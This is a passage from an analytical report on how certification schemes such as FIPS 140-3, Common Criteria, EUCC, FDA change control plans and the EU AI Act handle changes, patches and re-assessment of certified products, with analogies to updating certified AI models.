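| Security states | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The vendor has changed 6 of 54 items, or 11% of the total. The module still needs a full submission because the vendor has changed 3 of the 9 parameters, or 33%. If the vendor left one of those three alone, the share would fall to 22% and the change would qualify as an update.

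NIST's wording is unclear about changes of exactly 30%. NIST requires changes of less than 30%, but also says that no area can exceed 30%. A vendor that changes 3 of 10 services meets the second condition but not the first, so it would be wise to ask before paying for tests.

Some other changes require a full submission regardless of the percentages. These include raising the security level that the vendor claims in any of the standard's eleven areas and changing the module's physical form, such as turning a standalone device into a component of a larger one. Lowering a claimed level can go through as an update, but the laboratory must fully test the affected areas. Raising a level takes more testing because the higher level brings requirements that the laboratory has never checked on that module.

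### What the percentage misses

The count measures how widely a change spreads through the module's security functions, which is a reasonable guide to how much of the old test report still applies. If a third of the module's keys work differently, many of the earlier results are probably out of date, and starting again may be simpler than working out which ones are still valid.

But the count does not measure how dangerous a change is. In the invented example, the single changed algorithm could be the random number generator, and it would still count for 8%, the same as an algorithm that customers hardly use. A complete rewrite of an item also counts the same as a small adjustment to it.

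The total number of items also matters. Under the 30% rule, a module with three algorithms cannot change any of them, because one in three is 33%, but a library with 40 algorithms can change 11. The result also depends on how a vendor divides up its services. A change to key deletion affects one item out of three if the vendor lists key creation, storage and deletion as separate services, but one out of one if it lists them as a single service.

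NIST measures each change against the previously validated version, so a series of updates can add up to a different module. A vendor could replace all 10 of a module's services over five updates by changing two of them, or 20%, each time. The 30% rule has no equivalent of the Common Criteria check on combined changes.

This gap matters less under FIPS 140-3 because a laboratory tests every update. It checks all affected assertions and runs the full regression set, and the module has to meet current guidance each time. A bad change to the random number generator might pass the 30% rule but fail the tests. A crude count is tolerable because the percentage determines only whether the laboratory can rely on some of its earlier results. Counting also requires a list of separate items, and a model's weights provide no obvious equivalent.

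### Fixes, withdrawn algorithms and new casings

The vulnerability scenario covers security-relevant changes made in response to an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known security flaws. The laboratory confirms that the changes only correct the flaw, then tests the affected assertions and runs a shorter regression set. If the fix touches an algorithm, the laboratory may also have to repeat the algorithm tests. The CMVP updates the existing certificate and normally removes the vulnerable version from it.

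The transition scenario applies when NIST no longer accepts an algorithm for some purpose. Modules that rely on the algorithm can move to the Historical list, which holds validations that are no longer active. Vendors may use the scenario only for transitions that move modules to this list, and they may change only what the transition requires. The revised module gets a new certificate.

A vendor can sometimes respond to a transition by editing the module's documents without changing the code. For example, it might move an outdated function from the approved mode, which offers only functions that NIST accepts, into a non-approved mode. NIST still counts this as security relevant, because it changes which keys and services users can rely on. The laboratory must also confirm that no approved service depends on the outdated function.

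But NIST doubts that a vendor could make this change to a FIPS 140-3 module by editing only the documents. The standard requires the module to indicate when it is performing an approved service. Without a code change, the module would probably still indicate that the outdated function was approved.

A change to the physical enclosure is simpler. If the vendor replaces the casing without changing how the module operates, the laboratory tests the physical protection of the new casing. At security level 2 and above, the laboratory also submits a new physical test report.

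### How a module earns a new date

A full validation puts a module on the Active list for five years, until its sunset date. Most revalidations leave that date unchanged or copy it to the new certificate. Only a security-relevant update or a full submission sets a new date.

Suppose the CMVP validates a module on 1 March 2026, so that its sunset date is 1 March 2031. In 2028 the vendor corrects a flaw under the vulnerability scenario. The certificate now covers the corrected version, but its sunset date does not change. If the vendor instead submits a security-relevant update, which the CMVP validates on 1 June 2028, the new certificate runs until 1 June 2033.

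The difference comes from the requirements the module has to meet. A vendor that uses the vulnerability scenario can ignore most guidance published since the module's original submission, but must still follow NIST's continuing rules on managing known flaws. If NIST has since tightened its self-test requirements, the corrected module can keep its old self-tests. An updated module has to meet all the guidance that applies when the vendor submits it, including rules for unchanged parts.

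The sunset date therefore limits how long a module can go without a check against current requirements, however many fixes the vendor makes in between. A vendor can get a new date for an unchanged module by submitting it as a security-relevant update, but the laboratory must still check it against current guidance and run the regression set.

NIST has made one temporary exception to the five-year term, a two-year interim validation introduced to shorten its queue. For interim validations, the CMVP relies more on the laboratory's report and does less checking of its own. A vendor can convert one to a five-year validation through a further submission.

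### How the laboratory checks that nothing else changed

A narrow scenario is safe only if the vendor has made no other changes, deliberate or accidental. Suppose a programmer corrects a misspelt error message, but the new version also includes a colleague's unfinished change to how the module checks passwords. The vendor may honestly describe the release as a spelling correction, and a laboratory that tested only the error message would miss the change to the password check.

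NIST's rules are most detailed for a laboratory that did not test the original module. The vendor has to supply the design documents and source code, or the equivalent circuit descriptions, for both the validated version and the new one. It also supplies the current Security Policy and, for most kinds of code change, the previous test report. The laboratory then works through these steps:

1. It confirms that the supposed original is identical to the module that the CMVP validated.
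2. It examines each modification and decides whether the chosen scenario allows it.
3. It determines that the new version contains no other changes, including unintentional ones, beyond those that the scenario permits.

Step 1 is meant to ensure that the comparison starts from the right version. If the vendor had already altered the password check in the copy it presented as the original, the comparison would not show that change.

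A laboratory that tested the original module has its own records to compare with, but it still has to verify the vendor's account of the changes. For a non-security-relevant change, it can ask for the source code differences between the two versions, the design documents and the earlier report. A laboratory can see every altered line and still overlook an effect of the change, which is one reason it also runs tests.

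### What vendor affirmation does and does not assure

Laboratories cannot test a software module on every combination of operating system and processor that customers use, so NIST allows a vendor to recompile a validated module for an untested platform and affirm that it still complies, provided the source code does not need to change. At the lowest security level for operational environments, software can run on any general-purpose computer with the operating system named on the certificate or a compatible one. NIST defines "compatible" loosely. Compatibility may depend on how the vendor compiled the module, and belonging to the same operating system family could also be enough.

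A vendor cannot affirm a module moved to new hardware if the module was validated at level 2 or above for physical security, because the laboratory would have to test the new hardware's protection. If the move requires changes to the source code, the vendor needs a revalidation with tests.

When a vendor affirms a module on a new platform, a buyer knows that a laboratory has tested the same source code on at least one other platform and that the vendor accepts full responsibility for its claim about the new one. But the CMVP makes no statement that the module works correctly there or that its keys are as strong as they should be, and NIST requires the Security Policy to include this warning. In *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*, an article for customers of the testing laboratory atsec, Fabis advised that affirmation carries less weight than laboratory testing and that customers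 must decide whether to accept it.

The warning about keys is justified because a module may collect entropy from the timing of events in the computer, and in Linux that timing can differ between a hard disk and a solid-state drive. A library that creates strong keys on the tested server might therefore create weaker ones on an affirmed device, even with identical code. Ordinary use would probably not reveal the problem, because weak keys still encrypt and decrypt files correctly.

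Vendors often prepare the list of affirmed environments while the CMVP is still reviewing the module. In *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026), Geomys told users of the Go programming language's cryptographic module that the final stage of the review would be their last chance to request changes to the list. After validation, a vendor can still add platforms through the vendor-affirmed environment scenario, but it must work with a laboratory to submit the revised Security Policy.

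Users can also move a module to a compatible platform and affirm it themselves, under similar conditions. They may not modify it, and they may recompile the source code only if the Security Policy explains how and they follow its instructions exactly.

It can be difficult to tell whether vendor affirmation is enough or testing is needed for hybrid modules, which combine software or firmware with dedicated hardware. In February 2026 NIST added a comment on when hybrid modules that rely on a processor's built-in cryptographic features could use vendor affirmation and when they needed an environment update. In August it removed the reference to affirmation and directed vendors to the management manual, explaining that it had never meant the comment to override the manual's rules. Vendors that had based their plans on the February wording would have had to recheck them.

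### The earlier FIPS 140-2 scenarios

The present list divides up a shorter one from FIPS 140-2, the previous edition of the standard. Fabis described the four most common scenarios:

| FIPS 140-2 scenario | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-security-relevant change or new platform | Updated certificate with the old expiry date |
| 3 | Security-relevant changes below 30% | New certificate for five years |
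| 3A | Correction of a vulnerability in the CVE catalogue | Updated certificate with the old expiry date |
| 5 | Security-relevant changes above 30% | New validation |

The 30% limit and the rules on dates have carried over almost unchanged. The main difference is in the routine cases. The old Scenario 1 covered both harmless code changes and new platforms, but FIPS 140-3 separates them because they need different tests. NIST gave the new scenarios much of their present form in version 2.0 of the manual, from December 2023. According to the summary on NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024) page, that version introduced limited combinations of scenarios, regression testing requirements, and a reference to clarify what "security" means.

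By October 2025, laboratories could no longer submit FIPS 140-2 revalidations, according to a conference talk by Lawlor (2025), so the old scenarios are obsolete. But Fabis's planning advice still applies to the new ones. He suggested that vendors might revalidate only major releases, collect changes for 6 or 12 months, wait for customers to ask, or revalidate when they have to correct a critical vulnerability. Collecting changes means fewer submissions, but it also raises the percentages in the five areas, and a year of small improvements may take a module past 30% and into a full submission.

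## What happens when a new attack appears or a fix is urgent?

The rules for changed products apply when a developer modifies a certified product. But a product can also become less secure without being changed, because attackers find new methods or cheaper equipment. Similarly, a model certified as free of certain knowledge could become less secure if researchers found a new way to recover that knowledge. And once attackers know about a flaw, the developer may have to release a fix long before a laboratory can test it.

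### Testing an unchanged product again

Common Criteria maintenance does not cover newer attacks, so a certificate holder that wants to know whether its old product still resists attack can ask for a re-assessment, either when it sees a reason to or at regular intervals. A re-assessment is a new vulnerability analysis of the same version, at the level of resistance that its Security Target originally claimed.

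In a hypothetical case, a laboratory found in 2021 that an attacker could read a smart card's key with a certain kind of laser. It judged the attack too difficult to count at the card's assurance level, because few people could afford the laser or operate it. By 2026 any university department can buy a suitable laser and follow published instructions, so the laboratory's judgement is out of date even though the card hasn't changed.

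Version 2.2 of the Common Criteria rules describes what happens next:

1. The holder applies to the evaluation authority. It needs no impact analysis report, since it has changed nothing, but it should show, if it can, that its development environment still meets the requirements.
2. The laboratory that did the original evaluation takes its old list of potential vulnerabilities and rates each attack again.
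3. It searches public sources for vulnerabilities that people have discovered since, and adds them to the list.
4. It tries out attacks where necessary, including attacks on weaknesses that it had earlier set aside.
5. The authority issues a re-assessment report with the product's version, the guidance that applied and the level of resistance that the product reached.

The laboratory does not reread the design or repeat the functional tests, so a re-assessment should take much less work than a full evaluation. The laboratory also has to work from the original Security Target and cannot add a threat to it. If the Security Target assumes that no attacker can touch the device, the laboratory will not consider laser attacks, even if lasers have become cheap.

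The effect on the certificate depends on the result and on whether the authority publishes the report, which is the holder's choice:

| Result | Report published | Report not published |
|---|---|---|
| The product still reaches the claimed level | The authority extends the certificate's validity | No change |
| The product no longer reaches it | Validity stays the same, but the authority must make the level reached public | The certificate is no longer valid and goes to the archive |

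A product that fails can therefore keep its certificate, as long as buyers can see the lower level. This is reasonable because the card may still suit a buyer who needs only moderate protection. The rule for unpublished failures stops a holder from using a valid certificate to hide a bad result.

However, the holder can avoid a bad result by never applying for re-assessment. Version 2.2 lets the holder decide whether to apply, although a national scheme may be stricter. A buyer who finds a valid certificate from four years ago and no re-assessment report cannot tell whether the product would pass today, since perhaps nobody has checked.

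### Expiry dates and the Historical list

FIPS 140 deals with ageing mainly through sunset dates, after which the CMVP moves a module to the Historical list. What a US agency may do with a module depends on its status, as NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* explain:

| Status | Use by federal agencies |
|---|---|
| Active | New and existing systems |
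| Historical | Existing systems only, including further purchases for them |
| Revoked | None |

A module does not become weaker when it reaches its sunset date, so moving it to the Historical list is not a finding that it is insecure.

The largest move of this kind came from the change of standard. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2020) page announced that the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates would become historical in September 2026, and NIST's later schedule set the date as 22 September. The move appears to have gone ahead, since NIST's overview page gave a total of over 1,000 active modules in April 2026 and its list had 754 certificates in mid-November.

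A vendor whose FIPS 140-2 module passed in 2023 had about three years on the Active list instead of five. NIST tried to reduce the effect on agencies by advising them to keep using these modules until FIPS 140-3 replacements became available. It also reminded buyers that the choice of FIPS 140-3 modules might be limited for several years.

### Withdrawn algorithms

When cryptographers lose confidence in an algorithm, NIST can act against only the modules that use it, before their sunset date. One example concerned key wrapping, in which a module encrypts one key with another to store or send it. According to NIST's *Archived Notices*, the agency confirmed in December 2017 that it would stop accepting older key-wrapping methods at the end of that month. It would move active modules with those methods to the Historical list, and vendors with modules in the queue had to submit compliant versions.

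Some vendors could address the issue by revising the Security Policy and certificate without changing the module. From July 2018, this option was no longer available to modules already on the Historical list. These revisions did not extend any module's sunset date.

NIST does not always keep to its timetable. It had also planned that after 2017 it would allow only the methods of key establishment, by which two parties agree on a shared key, that appear in its own publications. In October 2017 it postponed the restriction because many common protocols relied on methods that its publications did not yet include. One of these was an old way of padding messages for RSA encryption, which attackers can exploit unless the programmer takes special care. NIST knew this but still asked users whether to keep allowing the method in certain protocols. Withdrawing approval at once would have left many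 systems without a validated way to establish the keys they needed every day.

NIST is planning the next transition before the attack is possible. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA and several other widely used algorithms, and an adversary can record encrypted data now to decrypt later. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing these algorithms. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026), NIST will deprecate them after 2030, meaning organizations can still use them at some risk, and disallow them after 2035. The most sensitive federal systems must switch earlier, by the end of 2030 for key establishment and 2031 for digital signatures. NIST wrote that earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years.

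Agencies can meet those deadlines only with modules that the CMVP has validated for the new algorithms. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 23 such modules among 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026, or less than 3%. Only 14 of them covered the new signature algorithm. Hurst worries that an agency may have a legal deadline for adopting better cryptography and no validated product that meets it.

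### Flaws that certified products carried

Dates and transitions don't address a weakness that nobody has noticed. The 808bits blog article *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) lists several flaws that vendors shipped inside FIPS-validated modules. Two came from the chipmaker Infineon. ROCA, published in 2017, was a fault in how its chips generated RSA keys, and it let attackers work out some private keys from the public ones. EUCLEAK, published in 2024, let an attacker with physical access to the device recover a signing key from its electromagnetic emissions.

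A key with the ROCA weakness still encrypts and decrypts correctly, and a chip with the EUCLEAK weakness still produces valid signatures, so a laboratory that only checks whether outputs are correct would miss both. Finding ROCA required looking for a pattern in the keys, and finding EUCLEAK required putting a probe next to the chip. Manufacturers also build such chips into their own products, so a flaw that one laboratory misses in a chip can reappear in many separately certified products.

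808bits describes another case, in which self-tests required by FIPS 140 introduced a flaw into a version of the YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely. That version had a FIPS certificate but was weaker than the consumer model. Repeating the conformance tests would probably not have exposed the flaw, since the device complied with the standard.

The article's examples show, as intended, that a certificate settles only a narrow question. They don't show how often certified products have such flaws, or whether uncertified products have more. The author still considers "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum for buyers.

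### Patch first, validate afterwards

Once a flaw in a validated module is public, a federal agency has to choose between installing an unvalidated patch and continuing to run validated software that attackers know how to break. If it installs the patch, NIST treats the module's encryption as plaintext.

NIST strongly recommends patching quickly to deal with the known risk, then following up with an expedited validation. It urges vendors to take the patched version to a laboratory without delay. But it leaves the decision to patch to each organization's own rules on patches and risk, because the CMVP has neither the information nor the authority to make that decision.

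NIST's advice is more consistent with its plaintext rule than it seems. The rule protects agencies from encryption that no independent body has examined. A laboratory has already examined most of the code in a patched module, and the few new lines fix a known flaw. Those lines could introduce another flaw, but the old version certainly has one. The argument is weaker for an agency that never uses the faulty function, which might sensibly wait for the laboratory to examine the patch.

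The validated status moves from one version to the other in the course of a repair:

| Stage | Old version | Patched version |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw becomes public | Validated, with a known flaw | Does not exist yet |
| The vendor releases a patch | Validated, with a known flaw | Corrected, but not validated |
| The CMVP updates the certificate | Normally no longer on the certificate | Corrected and validated |

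In the middle stage, an agency has to choose between a validated module and a corrected one. In the last stage, agencies that patched early become compliant again and those that waited lose their validated status, without either group taking further action. An agency that wants to stay compliant therefore has to patch eventually, and waiting only changes when it is out of compliance.

How long that period lasts depends on the vendor, the laboratory and the CMVP. The vulnerability scenario requires less testing, which shortens the laboratory's part, and the CMVP's part should be shorter too. In the April 2024 edition of its manual, NIST describes the queue for full submissions and security-relevant updates separately from the handling of all other submissions, including vulnerability fixes.

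According to NIST's page on patches, the expedited process is open to fixes for published CVEs and to other security-relevant bug fixes, but the manual's scenario covers only flaws in the CVE catalogue. A vendor that finds and fixes a flaw before it is listed there would be wise to ask the CMVP which description applies.

### A patch in practice

OpenSSL is a free software library that many programs use to encrypt their connections. The FIPS certificate covers only the FIPS provider, a separate component that contains the validated algorithms and that the rest of the library can load.

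The project received certificate 4282 for version 3.0.0 when the current release was already 3.0.7. A user signing as Tom.III asked on the project's mailing list whether he could combine the old provider with the newer library. He knew the project had fixed vulnerabilities in between, but he could not tell whether any affected the provider.

OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* page lists every catalogued vulnerability since version 3.0.0 and marks whether it affects the validated component. Most do not, including the eight from 2026 at the top of the table. Users can therefore install most fixes immediately and keep the validated provider, because the changed code lies outside the module's boundary.

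Some flaws do lie inside the module boundary. In May 2023 OpenSSL (2023) announced that the CMVP had updated certificate 4282 to cover the provider from version 3.0.8, which corrected two such vulnerabilities. A later copy of OpenSSL's page lists versions 3.0.8 and 3.0.9 on that certificate, so 3.0.0 is no longer on it. Even with the corrections, it was still a FIPS 140-2 certificate with an end date of 21 September 2026.

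New features take longer than fixes. OpenSSL 3.5, the first version with post-quantum algorithms, came out in April 2025, and the CMVP certified its provider in November 2026, about 19 months later by Hurst's count. The provider seems to have changed before certification, since OpenSSL once had version 3.5.4 in review and now lists 3.5.9 under the certificate.

Even then, a customer may have nothing to install. Hurst points out that some manufacturers build OpenSSL into their own program file, so updating the computer's copy doesn't change the program. A single program can also contain several copies, such as one for network connections and another for checking signatures. The customer then depends on the manufacturer to say which copies an update replaces and to release a version with the validated component. This applies to security patches as much as to new algorithms.

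### The queue

NIST publishes a daily list of the modules that the CMVP is working on, called Modules In Process. On 30 November 2026 NIST (2026) counted 181 of them. It gave the status of 172:

| Status | Modules |
|---|---|
| Under review by the CMVP | 69 |
| Laboratory answering the CMVP's comments | 52 |
| CMVP considering the laboratory's answers | 19 |
| Waiting for a review to start | 13 |
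| Waiting for the laboratory to submit again | 13 |
| Waiting for payment of NIST's fee | 3 |
| Final steps before the certificate | 3 |

Only 13 modules were waiting for a reviewer, nine of which had started waiting within the previous five weeks. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting since 2025, and the list doesn't include a reason. Unpaid fees might explain the delay, because a module can't move on to review until the laboratory has paid, but that is a guess.

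Modules waited much longer a year earlier. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs, a project that collects public certification data, shows that an Intel network module that joined the list by June 2025 waited 250 days for a review. It also shows that Fortinet's wireless access points waited up to 183 days at the same stage. Part of the improvement since then may not be real, because NIST restarts the date whenever a module changes status, so a module that has gone back to an earlier stage looks newer than it is.

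Review is also only part of the wait. Laboratory testing comes first, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) counted 233 modules under test in June 2026, including a storage adapter that had been at its laboratory since August 2024. After review, the vendor and laboratory have to answer the CMVP's comments. By the end of November, one Cisco router had been with its laboratory for ten months while the CMVP waited for answers. NIST cannot shorten this delay by hiring more reviewers, because it depends on the vendor's reply.

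The list does not show the scenario under which a vendor submitted each module, so outsiders can see how long modules wait in general but not how long an urgent vulnerability fix takes, which an agency with an unpatched system would most want to know.

### Attempts to shorten it

NIST already described the CMVP's backlog as "significant" on its website in September 2020, when the program was starting to accept FIPS 140-3 submissions alongside FIPS 140-2 ones. In June 2024 the CMVP began issuing two-year interim validations. The first went to modules submitted before January 2024, so each had waited at least five months.

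According to NIST, the interim option has greatly sped up processing. It also postpones some of the work, because vendors that want the full five years have to submit again. An interim validation from June 2024 expired in June 2026. Until then, buyers relied more than usual on a report from a laboratory that the vendor had paid.

NIST also expects automation to reduce the backlog, and now asks laboratories to submit reports in a standard format that its software can process. Software can check whether a report is complete and consistent, but it is less clear how far software can replace the exchange of comments. In November, 71 of the 172 modules were at that stage.

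### The Go module

Geomys' module for the Go programming language shows how long each step can take. The company had two versions in the queue in close succession. Version 1.0.0 is part of Go 1.24 and later, and version 1.26.0 came out with Go 1.26. sec-certs has daily copies of NIST's list, from which the stages of both can be worked out, at least to within a few days:

| Stage | Version 1.0.0 | Version 1.26.0 |
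|---|---|---|
| On NIST's list | 20 May 2025 or earlier | 22 April 2026 |
| Payment of the fee | Not recorded | 5 days |
| Waiting for a reviewer | 200 days | 82 days |
| Under review | 116 days | 29 days |
| Laboratory answering comments | 15 days | 34 days |
| CMVP considering the answers | 11 days | 55 days |
| Certificate | 27 April 2026 | About 13 November 2026 |
| Total | 342 days | 205 days |

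The CMVP started on version 1.26.0 much sooner than on the earlier version and reviewed it faster. But the comments took 89 days, compared with 26 for the earlier version, perhaps because the newer module had more features that were new to the reviewers, including a post-quantum signature algorithm and its own source of randomness.

These figures leave out the time before submission. In its *Go and FIPS 140 November update* (2025), Geomys planned to submit the next version of its module, then numbered 2.0.0, in January 2026. That version needed a separate NIST validation for its source of randomness, and Geomys' laboratory had told it that the queue for those, once quick, now took up to three months. In February 2026 Geomys reported that NIST had sent comments and that the laboratory had not collected some data the tests might require. Geomys also said that the test procedures did not appear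 to be public. In its *Go and FIPS 140 March update* (2026), Geomys announced that the certificate for the randomness source had arrived, and the module, now called 1.26.0, joined the main queue in April.

By then Go 1.26 was in general use. When the CMVP certified version 1.0.0 on 27 April, its successor had been available for more than two months, and users waited until November for the successor's certificate. They could choose either version when they built their programs. Geomys introduced a build setting named "certified" in its *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026). The setting selects whichever version has a certificate and moves to a later one when the CMVP approves it. A separate setting selects the version still under review. Customers that must have a validated module and those that prefer the newest code can then use the same programming tools.

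The certificate for version 1.0.0 also shows how a sunset date can pass from one certificate to another. NIST's *Certificate #5247* page gives a sunset date of 26 April 2031, which a July 2026 update did not change. Cisco sells the same module under its own name, and sec-certs' *Cisco Go Cryptographic Module based on the Geomys Go Cryptographic Module* (2026) records a validation on 10 June 2026 with the same sunset date. Version 1.26.0 went through a new validation, and NIST lists its sunset date as 12 November 2031.

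The two certificates also differ on key strength. The certificate for version 1.0.0 includes a warning that it gives no assurance of the minimum strength of the keys the module generates. The certificate for version 1.26.0 has no such warning for generated keys, probably because NIST had validated the new source of randomness. Between April and November 2026, then, users who insisted on a certificate had a module for which the CMVP gave no assurance of minimum key strength, while users who accepted an uncertified version had one with a tested source of randomness.

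## Who decides that a change is minor, and can that be agreed in advance?

Under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3, the vendor first judges whether its own change is minor. A Common Criteria authority normally checks that judgement using the vendor's written account, whereas a FIPS 140 laboratory examines the changed module itself. Both schemes review changes after the vendor has made them, which suits a product with one or two releases a year better than a model released every month. Some newer schemes let a certifier or regulator approve a kind of change in advance.

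### Who checks the developer's account

Under Common Criteria, the developer handles maintenance and evaluators handle re-evaluation, so the developer's own analysis largely determines whether an evaluator sees the change. The authority formally decides whether the change is minor, but the rules only require that it receive documents, not the changed product or its source code. A FIPS 140-3 laboratory, by contrast, can ask for the source code of both versions and runs its own tests.

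The difference matters most when the developer has made an honest mistake, such as the unfinished password change that slipped into a spelling correction in the earlier example. A laboratory that compares the two versions line by line should notice the mistake. A Common Criteria authority would learn of it only if the developer had noticed it, because the developer's report can list only the changes the developer knows about.

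The schemes differ less in some cases, because Common Criteria uses laboratories for subset evaluations and FIPS 140-3 accepts vendor affirmation for untested platforms.

### Trust and consistency

Common Criteria explicitly relies on the developer. Version 2.2 assumes that authorities have "an appropriate level of trust" in the developer and in the evidence it supplies, but it doesn't define "appropriate" or explain how an authority should establish that trust. Developers must return to the authority that oversaw the original evaluation, which probably helps because that authority can compare each new report with the developer's earlier ones. A company with its first certificate has no earlier reports to compare.

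FIPS 140-3 moves much of this trust from the vendor to the accredited laboratory.

The other assumption, that a process exists to keep authorities consistent, looks weaker. The Common Criteria rules say only that the authorities' recorded reasons "may" feed into a consistency process, and the phrase "any such" process suggests that none existed when the rules were written. A lenient authority in one country could therefore affect buyers in many. FIPS 140 has less need for such a process because a single programme issues all the certificates.

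The European Union has gone further with EUCC, its own certification scheme based on Common Criteria. The consolidated rules from the European Commission (2025) include peer assessments, in which at least two experts from certification bodies in different member states examine another body's work. For assurance level "high", they review at least two product evaluations. Their instructions don't require them to review a maintenance decision, so they could approve of a body's evaluations without seeing how it classifies changes.

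The EU has also written the two classes into law, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025). A minor change does not adversely affect the assurance expressed in the certificate, and a major change may do so. The word "may" puts the burden on the developer, because a change counts as major if nobody can tell whether it weakens the assurance.

### The case for and against relying on the developer

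The developer knows more about the change than anyone else. Its programmers know why they altered a routine and which other parts depend on it, while a laboratory has to work this out from documents and code before testing. The developer can also start its analysis before the change is finished, and it avoids paying outsiders to repeat tests it has to run anyway.

There may also be too few independent assessors to check everything. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, for AI systems it classes as high-risk. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, the provider does this check alone. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the Commission can require independent assessors for more of these systems, but it must consider how effective self-assessment has been and whether the assessors have enough capacity.

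However, the developer has an interest in calling changes minor. If the authority accepts a major change as minor, the developer avoids the cost and delay of a re-evaluation while its customers bear most of the risk, whereas calling a minor change major means paying for unnecessary work. Even a scrupulous developer will therefore tend to call doubtful changes minor. Its impact analysis may also miss a flaw for the same reason the developer introduced it, such as misunderstanding how two parts of the product interact.

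Laboratories also have an interest in calling changes minor, though a weaker one, because vendors choose and pay them. A laboratory with a reputation for calling changes major might lose customers. But its accreditation is worth more than any one contract, and the CMVP's questions delay enough modules to suggest that its reviewers don't simply approve the laboratories' reports.

The evidence doesn't settle which arrangement classifies changes better. The ROCA and EUCLEAK flaws reached customers despite laboratory testing, but they were weaknesses in the original products, not misjudged changes. For Common Criteria, the most useful figures would be how often authorities reject a developer's claim that a change is minor, and how often a maintained version later turns out to have a flaw that a re-evaluation would have caught. The rejection rate is hard to calculate from public records because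 Common Criteria requires a maintenance report only for changes that the authority has accepted.

### Patches approved in advance

A certifier can avoid part of this problem by examining the developer's procedure for making changes instead of waiting for each change. EUCC allows this for patches. A developer applying for a certificate can include a patch management procedure in the evaluation, and the European Commission requires the procedure to have three parts:

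- the process by which the developer writes and releases patches
- the technical mechanism by which the product accepts them
- a set of evaluation activities to check how well that mechanism works

The laboratory verifies that the developer has built the mechanism it described and that the mechanism works as claimed. It also checks that the certified part is separated well enough from the rest of the product that changes outside it cannot affect security inside it. The certification body publishes the outcome in its report.

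After certification, the developer can apply patches under this procedure in three cases. In each it has to act within five working days:

| Patch | What the developer does | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only functions outside the certified part | Reports it to the certification body | No change |
| Makes a minor change agreed beforehand | Sends it to the laboratory for review | The certification body decides on a new version |
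| Corrects a confirmed flaw with critical effects on security | Sends it to the laboratory for re-evaluation, and may release it meanwhile | New certification work begins |

The rule for the second case is slightly unclear. The general wording lets the developer apply the patch and then take the required steps, but only the third case expressly allows release while the laboratory is still working. A cautious developer would ask its certification body before releasing a patch of the second kind.

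A major change that fixes a newly found but less serious flaw has no fast route and goes through the ordinary review of the certificate. Customers can therefore wait longer for a fix to a moderate flaw than for a fix to a critical one. The reasoning, which resembles NIST's advice to patch first and validate afterwards, is that only a serious known flaw clearly outweighs the risk of an unexamined fix. The distinction gives a developer in a hurry a reason to describe its flaw as critical, and the patch rules themselves don't specify who has to confirm that it is.

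The December 2025 amendment did not change the patch rules, but it affects how often developers will need them. The European Commission now lists fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, so most urgent security fixes inside the certified part need the third case or a re-evaluation before release.

### Change plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers agree future changes to AI medical devices when they first apply to sell them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan contain:

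- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. Manufacturers can use this option in all three of the FDA's main routes to market, from the route for devices similar to those already on sale to the stricter one for high-risk devices. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, says the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new submission.

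A hypothetical manufacturer sells software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. It might plan to retrain the software every three months on images from new types of scanner. The plan's methods section would name a fixed set of test images never used for training, and the detection rates each new version must reach on old and new scanners. The impact assessment would consider whether retraining could make the software worse on the old scanners. The manufacturer could not rely on this plan if it later wanted the software to read children's scans.

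Unlike a Common Criteria impact analysis, an authorized plan commits the manufacturer to tests and pass marks before it knows the results, so it cannot choose a standard that its new version happens to meet. The FDA published its guidance on these plans in August 2025, and the guidance page gives no figures on how many plans the agency has authorized or how the updated devices have performed. The FDA's acceptance of the method suggests that a regulator considers it workable, but results from hospitals would be better evidence that it works.

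A plan also has to limit how often the developer may try again. The removal certificate for the invented model in the first section requires a score under 30% on 1,000 four-choice questions. Suppose an update brings back about 9% of the answers, raising the model's expected score to 32%. It will still pass by chance about 8% of the time. If a developer trains five slightly different versions of this update, tests each one and releases the first that passes, the chance of finding a passing version is roughly 34% (1 − 0.92⁵), assuming their scores vary independently. The developer might regard this as ordinary tuning. A laboratory that received only the successful version would see one genuine pass, so the plan would have to require the developer to record every attempt.

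### Foreseen changes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act uses a similar idea, but the developer itself often gives the approval. A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains that a change meets this definition if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

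Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and recorded them in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the assessment should also have covered these changes. This condition matters because a provider could document a change without examining its effects.

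The recital describes continued learning as a system "automatically adapting" how it carries out its functions. A language model that a developer retrains in its own data centre and releases each month does not obviously do this, since its weights stay fixed between releases. The developer would probably have to rely on the general definition and show that it had foreseen the update. CERRE considers both routine retraining on new data of the same kind and replacing the general-purpose model inside a high-risk system with a newer one to be open questions.

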